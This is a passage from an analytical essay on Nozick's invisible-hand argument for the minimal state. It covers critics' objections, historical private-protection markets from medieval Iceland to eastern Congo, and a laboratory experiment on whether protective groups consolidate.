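The protection story contains both. Nozick expected mutual-protection clubs to break up if they had no way of judging quarrels between members, so nearly all the surviving clubs would have one. One club might have adopted its procedure because a founder liked courts, and another might have copied a neighbour. These histories explain why each club has a procedure, but only the break-up of the other clubs explains why all the survivors do. Clients who leave a losing agency, by contrast, are adjusting to each other's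 choices. Nozick did not classify all his steps, but they divide roughly like this:

| Step | Process | What people are trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clubs that cannot judge members' quarrels break up | Filtering | Win their own quarrels |
| Clients leave the losing agency, which eventually closes | Equilibrium, then filtering | Get better protection |
| A border forms between two agencies | Equilibrium | Live where their own agency is strong |
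| Agencies set up common courts | Deliberate agreement | Avoid costly fights |
| The dominant agency forbids risky enforcement | Deliberate policy | Protect its clients |
| The agency compensates independents | Deliberate policy | Pay what it owes |

Nozick also noted that some adjustments never settle, and clients' movement around Sanders's circle of three agencies may be one of them.

### Decisions by executives

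Clients switch agencies for private reasons, but executives deliberately sign treaties and forbid independents. Mises Daily reports Childs's objection that an invisible hand cannot be responsible for an agency's decision to enforce its monopoly, because that decision is conscious and highly visible. But clients also buy their policies deliberately, and Nozick needed only to show that people did not act in order to create a state.

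The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit set a stricter test in "Invisible-Hand Explanations" (1978). As Curren reports it, a mechanism must combine the separate actions of many individuals into a pattern that they neither foresee nor intend. By this test, the explanation would fail if a client who had read Nozick joined the larger agency expecting a monopoly, even if he joined for the same reason as everyone else.

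Curren thinks this rules out too much. People in a competitive market may foresee the price of beets and even try to bring it about, but this is irrelevant if they have no power over the price. He would exclude only cases in which one person or group has the power to produce the result, foresees it and tries to produce it.

The movement of clients passes Curren's test, because no single client can make an agency dominant. It is less clear that the ban on independents passes. The executives have the power to impose it, and they can easily foresee that it will leave their agency as the only effective judge of who may use force. They may also want that result, but their motives would be hard to separate, since a firm that protects its clients from bad procedures also gains by having no competitors. Even if the executives think only of their clients, a single organisation's decision is not much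 like the scattered actions of Schelling's residents.

Whether a federation of agencies arises by an invisible hand depends on how it forms. If ten agencies sign 45 separate agreements, one for each pair, each pair may want only to end its own fights, and together they may produce a legal system that none of them planned. If all ten sign one treaty to create a common court, they have agreed to the system. Such a treaty is close to a social contract, although the parties are firms and their clients may never have thought about it.

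### Why would the agency pay?

Nozick thought compensation could be part of an invisible-hand process because executives who pay particular people what they owe them need not intend to found a state. This is reasonable if the executives do pay, but Davidson (1977), in *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, objected that Nozick had given no good reason to expect them to. Davidson accused him of switching between how people would act and how they ought to act, when only claims about how they would act can support an invisible-hand explanation. Monopolies do not usually give their services away, and a duty to do so does not make it profitable.

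In the earlier example with five independents, compensation added about $21 to each client's fee. A dominant agency might be able to charge the extra $21 and keep it.

Davidson also asked what would happen if people could buy shares in the agency. New owners might end the subsidised protection to increase profits, turning the minimal state back into an ultraminimal one. Managers who planned to extend protection to more people could bet against the agency's shares before the cost became public. He thought a federation was even less likely to pay for such protection. Its members might include firms that protected only long-haul truckers or valuable gems, and he saw no reason for them to protect strangers for free.

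Nozick anticipated the main problem, admitting that his explanation would be more convincing if the operators of an ultraminimal state had some incentive besides morality to pay compensation. He relied instead on his assumption that people generally do what they ought to. But a few dishonest executives could withhold the money even if most people in the territory are honest.

The agency might have an incentive to help unprotected independents if they might cause trouble and helping them cost less than policing them. But the money would then go to the wrong people. The poor independent whom the agency owes $550 probably cannot do it much harm, while a rich one whom it owes nothing could hire fighters. Competition also would not remove an agency that refused to pay, because a dominant agency has no strong rival in its territory.

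It is also unclear why an agency that started paying independents would continue. Curren argues that explaining how a pattern arose does not by itself explain why it lasts. In Schelling's model, the preference that makes people move also keeps them in place once it is satisfied. Fear of losing disputes could similarly keep clients with a dominant agency, but it would not keep the agency paying independents.

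According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick never responded to the many critics of his book, so later readers have had to answer for him. The philosopher Bader, in *Counterfactual justifications of the state*, accepts that the last step depends on morality rather than incentives. He doesn't think this is a problem, because Nozick was asking what would happen if institutions violated nobody's rights, and an agency that withheld compensation would violate someone's rights. This works as a defence of the moral argument, but Nozick's story still gives more reason to expect profit-seeking firms to produce an ultraminimal state than a minimal one.

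### What a false story can teach

In *Nozick, Anarchism and Procedural Rights*, Paul (1977) separates two of Nozick's claims: that something like a state will emerge naturally from anarchy, and that its emergence is morally necessary and proper. The first could be true without the second, since gangs may also emerge naturally.

Nozick offered his account as what the philosopher Carl Hempel had called a potential explanation, one that would be correct if everything in it were true and the process it describes had operated. He did not say that any real state arose this way. A potential explanation can fail because it relies on a false general law, such as a mistaken rule about when clients change agencies. It can also fail because it starts from false facts, for instance about how well people behave without a state. Or it can describe a process that could have produced the result when something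 else, such as conquest, did. Nozick thought we could still learn nearly everything he wanted to know from an explanation that failed only in this last way.

He was right that such a story can be useful. Suppose a government had ordered the people in Schelling's row to live apart. Schelling's model would show that lifting the order might not end their segregation, even though it would not explain how the segregation arose. Similarly, if Nozick's process works, abolishing a state that began with conquest might only lead to another state. If the process does not work, however, we learn much less from the story.

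Davidson argued that Nozick's explanation of the state does not work, partly because it fails to explain why states have borders. A risky enforcer can threaten the agency's clients from any distance, so he asked why the agency would not have to keep absorbing outsiders until it protected the whole earth. Nozick could answer that an agency can prohibit risky enforcement only by people within its reach, and that it owes compensation only to those whose enforcement it prohibits.

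Rothbard made a different objection in the chapter reprinted by Mises Daily. He argued that every state whose origins are known began in violence and conquest, so Nozick's story cannot justify any of them, even one that later became minimal. He concluded that Nozick should join the anarchists in calling for existing states to be abolished, and then wait for the invisible hand to produce a new one. Nozick's own theory of property supports this objection. He held that a thief does not become entitled to his loot just because his victims could have given it to him.

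Rothbard added that even an innocent origin would not justify a state today, because people cannot permanently sign away their own rights, let alone those of their descendants. This argument works better against a social contract than against Nozick, whose clients make no such permanent commitment. But Rothbard was right that a state's origin does not settle whether it is acceptable now, since an agency may start robbing clients it won fairly, and a state founded by conquerors may come to protect people well. People deciding whether to resist a state therefore need to know how it treats them as well as how it began.

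### Using the story to repair a state

What the story can justify depends on whether it shows that a minimal state *could* arise without violating rights or that one *would*. Warren points out that Nozick did not need such a complicated story to prove that a just state is possible, since he could have imagined everyone agreeing to one. Showing that a state could arise justly without universal agreement would refute anarchists who think this is impossible, but it would not justify any existing state.

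Bader answers Rothbard by relying on the claim that a minimal state would arise. If someone steals a car, justice normally requires him to return it, because the owner would still have it if the theft had not happened. Bader thinks Nozick applied the same idea to political institutions. To repair the injustice in a state's past, people should turn it into the kind of institution that would have arisen if no state had violated anyone's rights. If that institution would have been a minimal state, existing states should become minimal, and nobody has to abolish them first. This repairs only the institutions, so people may still have claims to property that earlier governments took from them.

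On Bader's reading, Nozick needed an invisible hand because a useful comparison should stay as close as possible to real history. Removing the violations of rights and letting people pursue their usual aims changes that history much less than imagining a whole population agreeing to a social contract. Bader adds that if Nozick was right, many different starting points would lead to a minimal state, so the details of the imagined history would not matter much.

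But this makes the justification depend on the economics of protection. Bader accepts that if no agency would become dominant, the same reasoning would support anarchy with many competing agencies. Warren thinks that one agency could become dominant but that stable competition is more likely, so he rejects this version of the argument.

The conflict models create a further difficulty for Bader, because they predict lasting rivalry under some conditions and a single winner under others. What justice requires of a government today might then depend on how decisive weapons would have been in a history that never happened. Bader allows for degrees of justification, so a reform could make a state more legitimate by repairing some of its past injustices. But reformers would still have to estimate what institutions would have existed without those injustices.

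### Foreseeing the monopoly

If a monopoly grows out of thousands of separate purchases, no client is guilty of imposing it on the others. The result may still be bad, as in Nozick's prisoner's dilemma, and foreseeing it may not prevent it. Nozick imagined anarchists who understood his story and feared the state it ends with. Each would still do better by joining an agency, and one person's refusal would not stop the process. A client who foresees the monopoly and joins anyway therefore has a fairly good excuse.

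Nozick also thought that people who foresee the monopoly may not stop it by force, because the danger depends on a later decision to do wrong. He compared a growing agency to a country that is building up its army. If there is a 20% chance that the country will choose to attack its neighbour once it is stronger, the neighbour may not attack first. But if the country were about to use a device with a 20% chance of conquering the neighbour, the neighbour could attack in self-defence.

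This limits what others may do by force, but the people who build up an agency can still be to blame. Its executives can foresee the monopoly and, unlike a single client, can do something about it. They could guarantee clients the right to leave, or let an outside court review the agency's bans while it is still weak enough to need the court's approval. If they do neither and a later manager turns to extortion, never having intended a monopoly does little to excuse them.

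The manager's guilt would not necessarily reduce the executives'. Nozick rejected the idea that each wrong carries a fixed amount of responsibility, so that blaming one person leaves less blame for another. If two people commit a murder together, each may receive the full punishment. He used this argument against people who persuade others to do wrong and then disclaim responsibility. It is less clear how far the argument applies to executives who only created the opportunity, but they are surely more to blame if the abuse was likely and they could have easily prevented it.

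## Historical markets for private protection and whether they consolidated

Bader's justification for a minimal state works only if a market for protection would end with one agency. No society has had a pure market of this kind, but several have come close enough to be worth examining. In medieval Iceland, on the American frontier, in Sicily, in Russia after communism and in eastern Congo, people have paid chieftains, gunmen, mafiosi or militias for protection that no state reliably gave them.

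Nozick's process begins with customers leaving a protector they dislike, so it applies only if these customers could leave. If rivals killed other protectors or a king absorbed them, the survivor might look like a dominant agency, but Nozick's account would not explain how it won.

### Iceland's chieftains

Norse settlers began to reach Iceland around 870, and by about 930 they had a parliament and courts but no king, army or police. Chieftains held power. Byock (2022), in *Viking Age Iceland*, estimates that there were about 36 chieftaincies at first and perhaps twice as many chieftains, since two or more people could share a chieftaincy. A chieftaincy was private property that its owner could sell, give away or leave to an heir. It entitled him to vote on laws and to appoint farmers as judges.

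Every farmer with political rights was the follower of a chieftain, who backed him in disputes. According to *The Decline and Fall of Private Law in Iceland* (Long 1994), a farmer could take his allegiance and fees to another chieftain without moving house. The courts had nobody to enforce their judgments, so the winner of a case did it himself with help from his relatives, friends and chieftain. A wrongdoer who refused to pay compensation lost the protection of the law, and anyone could kill him without penalty. A victim too weak to collect what he was owed could sell his claim to someone stronger.

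David Friedman analysed this system in a 1979 article, *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law*. He thought transferable claims answered the objection that private enforcement leaves the poor defenceless, because a powerful man could profit by taking over a weak victim's claim and pursuing it. In *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, Gogłoza (2018) reports that Friedman included a shortened version of the article in the second edition of *The Machinery of Freedom*, and that Iceland has played a key role in libertarian arguments ever since.

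Unlike the market in Friedman's book, Iceland had one parliament and one system of courts shared by all its chieftains, so they already formed a federation in Nozick's sense. Iceland therefore began roughly where Nozick's third outcome ends. It did not take the next step of stopping people from enforcing their own rights, because no common body had the men to do it.

### Who could change chieftain

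Gogłoza thinks anarcho-capitalists exaggerate how many Icelanders could choose their chieftain. Only people who owned or rented a farm could, and a tenant also needed his own dairy herd. At the start of the twelfth century, about 4,560 farmers had full political rights, in a population of some 60,000. Labourers and servants counted as followers of their master's chieftain. They could change masters on only a few days each year, and an able-bodied person who belonged to no household risked outlawry. Even a farmer could not follow a chieftain from another quarter of the country unless the law council gave that chieftain permission.

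Historians disagree about how many tenants there were and how free they were. Gogłoza cites one who counts about 2,500 leased farms in the twelfth century and considers their tenants only technically free. If all those tenants were among the 4,560 farmers, only about 2,000 farmers had a real choice. Another historian thinks that tenants were far fewer, even in the thirteenth century, and fairly independent.

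Still, the chieftains did compete. Jakobsson (2016), in *From Charismatic Power to State Power*, writes that they had to be energetic and charismatic to keep followers who could leave. Gogłoza adds that a chieftain who could not bring enough men to the assembly lost prestige and sometimes had to sell his chieftaincy. This resembles Nozick's declining spiral. An average chieftaincy would have had about 127 farmers (4,560 divided by 36), so losing a few dozen was serious.

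Yet this competition went on for more than two centuries without one chieftain taking control. Shared courts probably helped prevent this, since a follower of a minor chieftain could win a case without a battle. Many farmers also had friends on both sides of a quarrel and pressed the chieftains to accept arbitration.

### From many chieftains to a few families

Sigurðsson (2017), in *Friendship between Chieftains*, describes power concentrating slowly from the settlement of Iceland to the end of its independence. Jakobsson places the decisive change around 1190, when some chieftains began to rule districts instead of scattered followers.

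In that year Guðmundr Þorvaldsson, who had acquired two chieftaincies in the northern district of Eyjafjörðr, abolished its spring parliament, saying he wanted to avoid conflict there. Jakobsson thinks Guðmundr was presenting himself as a better guarantor of peace than the courts. Nozick's dominant agency takes over judging disputes for a similar reason, although nothing in Jakobsson's account suggests that Guðmundr compensated anybody.

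Marriages and inheritances joined other chieftaincies together, and the Church unintentionally contributed to the consolidation. In 1143 almost half the chieftains were also priests, but in 1190 the archbishop in Norway forbade priests to hold chieftaincies. In western Iceland, two chieftain families sent their sons into the Church, which made it easier for a rival family, the Sturlungs, to gain power. By 1220 a few families controlled most of the country and collected tributes of sheep and cheese from the farmers.

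Customers switching to stronger protectors seem to have contributed little to this consolidation. It looks more like a series of mergers, which made it harder to leave a lord because a farmer whose district had only one had no rival nearby to join. By 1220 Iceland resembled Nozick's second outcome, in which each territory has its own dominant agency.

The borders did not last, and Jakobsson suggests that the lordships were unstable because they had no tradition or legal recognition behind them. Each lord ruled on behalf of other chieftains, who still legally owned their chieftaincies. From 1235 the lords fought one another so fiercely that few survived. Two of the leading Sturlungs died in a battle in 1238, and agents of their enemy Gizur Þorvaldsson killed a third, the writer Snorri Sturluson, in 1241.

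By 1246 Þórðr Sighvatsson, another Sturlung, ruled the north, and Gizur opposed him from the south. Both were retainers of King Hákon of Norway, and they sailed to Norway to ask him to settle their differences. Nozick expected evenly matched agencies to take their disputes to a judge in much the same way, but the judge these two chose had an army and wanted to rule Iceland himself. In 1247 Hákon sent Þórðr home to bring Iceland under the crown. Three years later Hákon recalled him and gave the task to other chieftains.

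The farmers still had some say. Farmers in one western district were unwilling to follow the man the king had chosen for them, and Gizur avoided bringing up taxes with the farmers who supported him. But two northern districts accepted the king in 1256, most of the rest of the country followed in 1262 and 1263, and the east submitted in 1264. In the 1270s two former chieftains were the king's most important officials in Iceland, and Jakobsson remarks that little seemed to have changed.

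### Why the Icelandic system collapsed

Long, a libertarian philosopher, argues that Iceland fell because it was "not anarchistic enough", and blames the parts of the system that resembled a government. In 1096 or 1097 the parliament introduced a compulsory tithe. Solvason's thesis *Ordered Anarchy, State and Rent-Seeking* (1991) puts it at 1% of a farmer's wealth, which would be a tenth of his income if his wealth earned 10% a year. One of the tithe's four parts paid for church upkeep. The churches stood on private land, often a chieftain's, and the landowner received the money whatever his followers thought of him. Families with churches used this income to buy up chieftaincies. The law fixed the number of chieftaincies, so newcomers could not set up new ones to compete.

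This defence has a problem, because by Long's own account the parliament that passed the tithe consisted entirely of chieftains. The sellers of protection therefore voted themselves an income that their customers could not withhold. They also controlled the legal limit on the number of chieftains. Cowen and Sutter had called it speculative that a network of agencies would learn to tax, but if Long is right, Iceland's network of chieftains did so.

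Solvason reads the events similarly. As the population grew, chieftains became more powerful as arbitrators and church owners, and they began to sell legal and religious services together. Using their position to extract payments then became more profitable than long-term cooperation with their followers. Jakobsson gives the chieftains' greed a smaller role. In his account, an admired bishop, the parliament's law-speaker and a foreign-educated priest persuaded the farmers there to accept the tithe. They also introduced the Church's idea that authority covers a territory, which secular lords later copied.

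Nearly a century passed between the tithe and the first regional lordships, so the tithe cannot have been their only cause. Long treats the delay as proof that the system was stable, but consolidation may simply have been slow, as Sigurðsson's account suggests.

Durrenberger (1988) offers an economic explanation for Iceland's submission to Norway in 1262, arguing that the chieftains gave up their independence to keep their rank. They depended on imported luxury goods to maintain their position and had no state to secure it for them. In return for submitting, the Icelanders demanded that Norway send trading ships.

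Long also blames the kings of Norway, who had pressured Iceland since the 990s and encouraged its thirteenth-century quarrels. Norwegian pressure explains the loss of independence better than the concentration of power, since a few families already controlled most of Iceland by 1220 and King Hákon became the most important figure in its politics only after 1246. Nobody can know whether Þórðr or Gizur would have defeated the other without a king to appeal to.

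The wars may have been less deadly than they sound. Friedman estimated that the yearly rate of killing was about the same as the American murder rate when he wrote, close to 10 per 100,000, or about six deaths a year in a population of 60,000. But that estimate doesn't include the damage armies do to farms as they pass through, and farmers who had to feed and pay a warring lord had good reason to prefer a distant king.

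Iceland's history partly supports each side of the debate. Chieftains competed for followers within a shared legal system for two centuries or more without any of them becoming dominant, much longer than Nozick's two-page account would lead a reader to expect. But competition did not stop them from closing the market to newcomers, taxing their customers, and eventually buying or marrying into each other's territory.

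### The American West

The economists Terry Anderson and P. J. Hill tried to test Friedman's predictions on the American frontier between 1830 and 1900. Their 1979 paper, which Mises Daily reprinted as *The Not So Wild, Wild West*, describes several kinds of private enforcement. Settlers who farmed public land before the government offered it for sale had no legal title, so they formed land clubs to defend their claims. The club in Johnson County, Iowa, elected two marshals and seven judges, any five of whom could hold a court. Members of one club pledged not to trade or associate with anyone who ignored other people's claims. Cattle owners hired gunmen to deal with rustlers, gold miners wrote laws for their own districts, and wagon trains adopted constitutions.

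Some of these groups settled disputes much as Rothbard imagined. When an eight-member wagon company split into groups of five and three, a passenger who owned two mules and a horse left with the smaller group, and the larger group demanded $75 for the loss. Each side chose an arbitrator, those two chose a third, and the panel rejected the claim.

Anderson and Hill found no record of gunmen joining to form a "super-defense agency". They took this as evidence that large protection firms had no great advantage over small ones.

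This is not strong evidence against Nozick, because most of the groups did not compete for the same customers. Each mining district made the law for its own area, and a dissatisfied majority in part of a district could leave by founding a new one with its own boundary. Anderson and Hill admit that some private bodies became governments in the sense of having a virtual monopoly, but argue that small size and easy exit kept them honest. The frontier therefore had many small agencies, each dominant in its own area. The best exception is Colorado in 1860, where four governments operated at once, including miners' courts and people's courts. People took their cases to whichever they preferred, an arrangement that lasted two years.

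Other groups also had little time to consolidate. Wagon trains broke up on arrival, and Anderson and Hill themselves say the trains did not last long enough for anyone to organise a coercive government within them.

Their claim that the West was peaceful deserves some caution too. They report only 45 homicides in five cattle towns from 1870 to 1885, or 1.5 per cattle-trading season, but these towns were small. In a town of 2,000 people, 1.5 killings a year would be a rate of 75 per 100,000, although counting visiting cowboys in the population would lower it. In Shelby County, Texas, a vigilance committee called the Regulators formed in 1839 to fight a gang of thieves, the Moderators, and soon became as criminal as its enemy. The feud killed 18 people and stopped only when President Sam Houston of the Republic of Texas sent in the militia in 1844.

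Anderson and Hill wrote that governments were always "lurking in the background". American settlers brought shared ideas about property that they had learned under a state, and they knew the state would eventually follow them. Anderson and Hill also left out the long conflict between settlers and Native Americans, which they attributed to the lack of any common view about rights. This is a large omission, because agencies are most likely to fight when they disagree about who owns the land.

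### Sicily and Russia

In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), the sociologist Diego Gambetta argued that the mafia's main business is selling protection. He quotes a cattle breeder who knows that the butcher wants to cheat him and that the butcher expects the same from him, so they pay a third man, Peppe, a percentage of the price to guarantee the deal. Peppe provides a real service, but he would lose his income if breeders and butchers learned to trust each other, so he profits from letting some cheating continue. Nozick did not consider that a protector might profit by keeping his customers afraid.

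Gambetta traced Sicily's trade in private protection to the nineteenth century, when the end of feudalism put land on the market before the state could protect its new owners. Dozens of separate groups, called families, supplied the protection, each in its own village or city district. A shopkeeper who disliked his protector could hardly hire the family from the next district, so competition for customers was weak. But the families shared a name, and each gained from the fear the others inspired.

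Around 1957 the Mafia families of the Palermo area set up a commission to settle disputes between them. It broke up during a mafia war in the early 1960s and re-formed in the following decade. In the early 1980s a faction from the town of Corleone killed many of its rivals and took control of the commission. A federation of protectors thus turned into something like a dominant agency, but through murder and without customers having to switch protectors. The Italian state then convicted more than 300 mafiosi in a single trial that ended in 1987.

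Russian businesses in the 1990s had more choice, because gangs, private security firms and serving police officers all sold protection. Businesses called a protector a "roof", and nearly every firm needed one. *The Russian Mafia* (2001), by the criminologist Federico Varese, explains that the end of communism created many property owners without giving them courts or police they could rely on. It also put many men with experience of violence out of work. A 1992 law let security firms operate openly, and former police and KGB officers founded many of them. By the end of the decade there were more than 10,000 security firms.

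When two businesses had a dispute, their protectors, known as "roofs", met to settle it. In *Violent Entrepreneurs* (2002), the sociologist Vadim Volkov wrote that these meetings often ended in peaceful agreement because each side knew what the other could do. This supports Rothbard's and Friedman's view that protectors find fighting expensive, although rival gangs also killed one another in large numbers in the early 1990s.

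Many businesses later moved from gangs to legal security firms or to protectors with links to the police, and some gang leaders became ordinary businessmen. Customers therefore drifted towards the stronger supplier, as Nozick expected, but that supplier was stronger because of its connection to the state, which regained control after about 2000. No private firm came close to dominating the market in the roughly ten years it lasted, and the licensed firms were never free to fight each other for it.

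### Bandits who settle down

Two well-known theories hold that the state arises from force rather than from customers buying protection. In "Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development" (1993), the economist Mancur Olson compared roving bandits with a stationary one. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next gang would take whatever he left. A bandit who permanently controls a district gains more by taking a regular share and keeping other thieves out, because people then have a reason to produce.

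A stationary bandit gains when his subjects prosper, but only in proportion to the share of output he takes. If he takes a third, he will spend a dollar on protecting them only if it raises output by at least three dollars. His subjects may be better off than under roving bandits, but they have not agreed to his rule.

In "War Making and State Making as Organized Crime" (1985), the sociologist Charles Tilly described European states as successful protection rackets. To pay for wars against their neighbours, rulers suppressed rivals at home, taxed the population and protected taxpayers from other predators. Tilly considered protectors racketeers to the extent that they created the danger they offered protection against.

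In Tilly's account, rulers created national states without setting out to, so his theory, like Nozick's, is an invisible-hand explanation. But Nozick's clients look for a strong agency, whereas in Olson's and Tilly's accounts a strong group looks for people worth taxing.

The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra documented this in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government had lost control of large areas. For *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018), surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages. They interviewed randomly chosen households in private and trained local experts to reconstruct each village's history. This gave a yearly record from 1995 to 2013 of which armed groups controlled the villages and their 411 mining sites, and what the groups did there.

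He then used two jumps in world prices, which local armed groups could hardly have caused. In 2000, demand from electronics makers pushed the price of coltan, a mineral ore, from $90 to $590 a kilogram. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006. Coltan is harder to smuggle past a roadblock than gold, because a miner might produce 20 kilograms of coltan a day but only 1 to 10 grams of gold, which he can hide by swallowing it.

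When the price of coltan rose, armed groups took over the mines, taxed their output and protected the miners. When the price of gold rose, they settled mostly in the villages where miners spent their money, and they charged for work permits. Later they added taxes on people and markets, along with administrations and courts. A doubling of the coltan price raised an index of taxation, control and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and a doubling of the gold price raised a similar index in the villages by 0.33. These effects are modest but in the direction Olson's theory predicts.

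Sánchez de la Sierra recorded 615 episodes in which one group controlled a village:

| Who controlled the village | Share of episodes | Episodes in which households considered it legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Militia formed by the villagers | 18% | 75% |
| Regional militia | 19% | 20% |
| Armed group with outside ties | 37% | 17% |
| Congolese army units running their own rackets | 26% | 69% |

The village militias resemble the mutual-protection associations that Nozick starts with. They were popular, but Sánchez de la Sierra found no clear improvement in people's welfare under them, which he attributed to their weakness. Under all militias taken together, an index based on cattle, weddings and migration into the village was 0.24 standard deviations higher than where no group had control, and regional militias accounted for that gain. Under army units, the index was 0.32 standard deviations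 higher. There was no improvement under groups with outside ties. These comparisons are less reliable than the price results because armed groups may choose places that are about to prosper, though he adjusted for mineral prices and checked whether welfare had risen before a group arrived.

Nozick was therefore right that people get little from a weak protector, but villagers could not hire a better one. The strongest groups took the most profitable mines and villages, and a family that disliked its protector had to move or put up with him. No single group took over the region, where 132 armed groups were active in 2017. One of them, with 2,377 members, controlled 108 villages, taxed more than 38,000 adults and had its own laws, anthem and logo.

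A stationary bandit can also go back to roving. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues study a Congolese military operation that made it impossible for rebels to collect taxes. The rebels responded by plundering the people they had been taxing. As Olson thought, their restraint had depended on expecting to collect taxes again.

Sicily and Congo clearly fit Olson's and Tilly's accounts better than Nozick's, and so does Iceland after about 1220. Russia is a mixed case, because some customers could choose their protector but many first met him when he came to demand money. Nozick's peaceful story fits best in Iceland's first two centuries and in parts of the American West, where clients could leave. Neither produced a dominant agency over a large area while clients could leave easily.

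### Europe's many states

If protection tends towards monopoly, it is puzzling that Europe's rulers have competed for some 1,500 years without one of them gaining control of the continent. The Roman Empire governed about four in five Europeans at its height, and the historian Walter Scheidel showed in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that no later power has come close to that share for long. He attributed this partly to geography, because mountains and seas divide the continent and most of it lies far from the steppe, whose mounted armies pushed people elsewhere to unite into empires. He added that after Rome fell, kings lost much of their ability to tax and had to share power with nobles, towns and the Church.

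Europe did consolidate, though not under a single protector. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Most of the others, he wrote in a passage that Sánchez de la Sierra quotes, were "smashed or absorbed by other states-in-the-making". Each remaining state became the dominant protector in its own territory.

Consolidation had causes besides war. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt compared kingdoms with city-states and with the Hanseatic League, a federation of northern trading towns that protected its merchants and fought wars but had no sovereign or fixed borders. The League could not make its member towns keep the treaties it signed, so foreign rulers were reluctant to rely on its promises. Kings could bind everyone in their territory, and they also standardised coins, weights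 and laws, which attracted merchants. The League held its last general assembly in 1669. Its decline suggests that a federation that keeps the peace among its members, Nozick's third outcome, may still lose to a rival that can make commitments that bind all of its members.

### How much the cases can prove

| Case | Protectors | Could clients switch? | How protectors settled disputes | What happened |
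|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, c. 930–1264 | About 36 chieftaincies, then a few families | Farmers could, with limits | Shared courts and arbitration, later war | Mergers over three centuries, then rule by Norway |
| American West, 1830–1900 | Many local clubs and camps | Often, by leaving or splitting off | Arbitration and boycotts, some feuds | Small local monopolies, then American government |
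| Sicily, from the 1800s | Dozens of mafia families | Rarely | Meetings, a commission, wars | One faction won by killing rivals, then the state struck back |
| Russia, 1990s | Gangs, security firms and police | Sometimes, at some risk | Negotiation backed by force | The state regained control in about ten years |
| Eastern Congo, since the 1990s | 132 armed groups in 2017 | Mostly by moving away | Fighting and peace agreements | No winner |
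| Europe, since Rome | About 500 in 1500, about 25 in 1900 | Mostly by moving away | War and treaties | One protector per territory, never one for the continent |

Six cases are too few to estimate how often protection markets consolidate, and they are not a random sample. Friedman and Long chose Iceland, and Anderson and Hill chose the American West, because they wanted to show that order is possible without a state. Gambetta and Tilly were interested in how much organised crime and government have in common. A critic of private protection who began with Sicily and a defender who began with Iceland could reach opposite conclusions even if both described their cases accurately.

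The records are also uneven. States were the first to keep statistics, and Tilly noted that only successful states left good documentation. Protectors who kept the peace locally for a few generations and then disappeared may have left little trace. Hall (2018) asks whether theories of state formation have a hidden bias towards predicting a state. Such theories have trouble explaining how Iceland's farmers made difficult collective decisions for three centuries without an executive and with little or no taxation.

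The most serious difficulty is that states were nearby in every case except Europe, where the protectors became states themselves. A state can end a market for protection before any firm has time to win it, as happened in the American West and in Russia. It can also decide who wins by lending one side its authority, as King Hákon did. And it can keep weak firms in business by using police to prevent the wars they would lose.

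## Laboratory and simulated tests of the argument

Almost every historical market for protection had a state nearby, so nobody knows how those markets would have ended without one. Experimenters can leave the state out, give a few people or computer programs something worth stealing, and see whether one protector ends up in charge. But they also write the rules, and a rule about who may join whom can determine the outcome in advance.

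### Students who could rob each other

Smith and colleagues built their experiment around Nozick's argument. They recruited 72 undergraduates at George Mason University and ran twelve 40-minute sessions of six students each. The students sat at separate computers and did not know who the others were. Each began with 19 to 29 units of an imaginary good. Those who did better in a short quiz got more units, so that they would feel they had earned them.

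A unit left alone earned $0.00077 a second, or about $1.85 over a session. Students could instead move units into attack or defence, where they earned nothing but could not be stolen. Attacks followed the standard contest success function with decisiveness (*m*) set to 1, so 10 units in attack had an even chance of taking a unit from someone with 10 in defence.

In half the sessions, students could also form groups. Members shared their defence automatically and could lend each other their attack units, and a successful joint attack took one unit for every member who contributed. If every student has 10 units in attack and 10 in defence, a student acting alone who attacks another loner expects to gain half a unit. Three group members who attack the same loner together win 75% of the time and take three units, so each expects to gain three quarters of a unit. Group members are also harder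 to rob than loners. Students therefore had a good reason to join a group, and the design built in Nozick's premise that protection depends on relative strength.

Smith and colleagues measured efficiency as the share of all units left to earn, averaged over the session. It would be 100% if nobody ever attacked or prepared for an attack. The six sessions with groups went like this:

| Session | Efficiency | What happened |
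|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | A few short-lived groups formed in the last third |
| 2 | 34.4% | Two groups of three agreed to a truce and kept it |
| 3 | 17.6% | All six joined one group, went on robbing each other and split up |
| 4 | 26.7% | Two small groups lasted for much of the session, but four of the five students still active ended up in one |
| 5 | 13.3% | One group grew to five, and the sixth student could not get through its defence |
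| 6 | 51.4% | The stronger of two groups invited the others in, and all six ended at peace |

Efficiency averaged 27.7% in the sessions with groups and 35.1% in the six without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Smith and colleagues published the experiment in 2012, they suggested that groups might even make conflict worse. The evidence for this is weak, because the higher average without groups comes from two unusually peaceful sessions, with efficiencies of 61% and 88%. The other four were between 12% and 22%. Median efficiency was higher with groups (25%) than without them (18%).

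Their other evidence came from the chat, where students wrote "they" or "them" about ten times per session when they could form groups and about twice when they could not. Smith and colleagues took this as a sign that groups encourage people to think in terms of us and them. Groups may have that effect, but the three group sessions in which students used these words most were also the three most efficient.

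Smith and colleagues expected one group to take in all the active players, but concluded that this was not inevitable. They were right, but the results support Nozick more than that conclusion suggests. Three of the six sessions ended with all or nearly all the active students in one group, and session 5 produced something very like a dominant agency with one independent outside it. The largest group in sessions 4 and 5 grew late, so a longer game might have ended differently. The group in session 3 had no procedure for judging quarrels between its members, and Nozick expected such clubs to break up. Still, he thought consolidation was nearly certain, and it happened in only about half the sessions.

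The rules also made it hard to change sides. Only a group's founder could invite people, and he could not invite anyone who already belonged to another group. A student who wanted to join the winners had to leave his own group first, with no guarantee of an invitation. The winners had little reason to invite him, because members paid no fees and each new member left one fewer person to rob. Inviting a troublemaker was also risky, because founders could not expel anyone.

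### What brought peace

In every session that reached full peace, at least one student kept urging the others to stop stealing. Someone proposed stopping in all six sessions without groups, but in only three of the six with groups. In one session without groups, a student warned that "if someone gets greedy everyone else will just steal from them", and the truce held. In another, students returned units they had stolen.

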